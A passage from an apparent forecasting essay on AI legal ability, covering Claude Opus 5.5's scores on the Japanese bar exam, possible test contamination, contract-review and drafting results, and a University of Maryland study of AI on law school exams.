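Shin also tested Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model of 2026, on the multiple-choice section of the Japanese bar exam. It scored 173 out of 175 on the 2024 paper and 171 on the 2026 paper, while successful human candidates averaged 126.2 in 2026. The 2026 paper had been public since mid-2026, so a recent model could have trained on it.

Even a large leak would hardly change the forecast. If Opus 5.5 had memorised questions worth 30 per cent of the marks and got all of them right, its accuracy on the rest would still correspond to about 169 points on a full paper. If it had memorised 90 per cent, the figure would be 135, still above the average successful candidate's score. The measurements don't suggest a large leak either. Without the search tool, the smaller Qwen model got between 69 and 94 points on papers from 2019 to 2023 and 88 on the 2026 paper, so it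 had no clear advantage on papers that had been public for longer. That is only indirect evidence about Opus 5.5, which may have trained on different data.

For the narrow question, a forecaster could therefore expect the best system to get at least 165 points on the 2027 paper, unless the examiners change its format or difficulty.

The general question is much harder. Shin gave Opus 5.5 clauses from model contracts and found that its comments covered 47.5 per cent of the points from the official commentary. When it drafted whole contracts from a list of agreed terms, it scored 97.8 per cent. Opus 5.5 also did the marking, which may have raised both figures. No lawyers took the contract-review test, so a lawyer may score higher or lower than 47.5 per cent.

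Better models don't necessarily get better marks on new legal questions, either. ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* reports on a University of Maryland study in which professors graded AI answers to their own final exams on the same curve as their students' answers. OpenAI's o3 got grades from A+ to B. A year later, GPT-5.5 did no better and may have done slightly worse. Grades on a curve also depend on how well the students do, though, and the students may have improved.

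A forecast of legal ability in 2027 should therefore have a much wider range than the forecast of the exam score, and should give separate figures for contract review, drafting and written argument. To narrow the range, testers would have to give lawyers and AI systems new tasks of each kind, and have graders mark the answers without knowing who wrote them.
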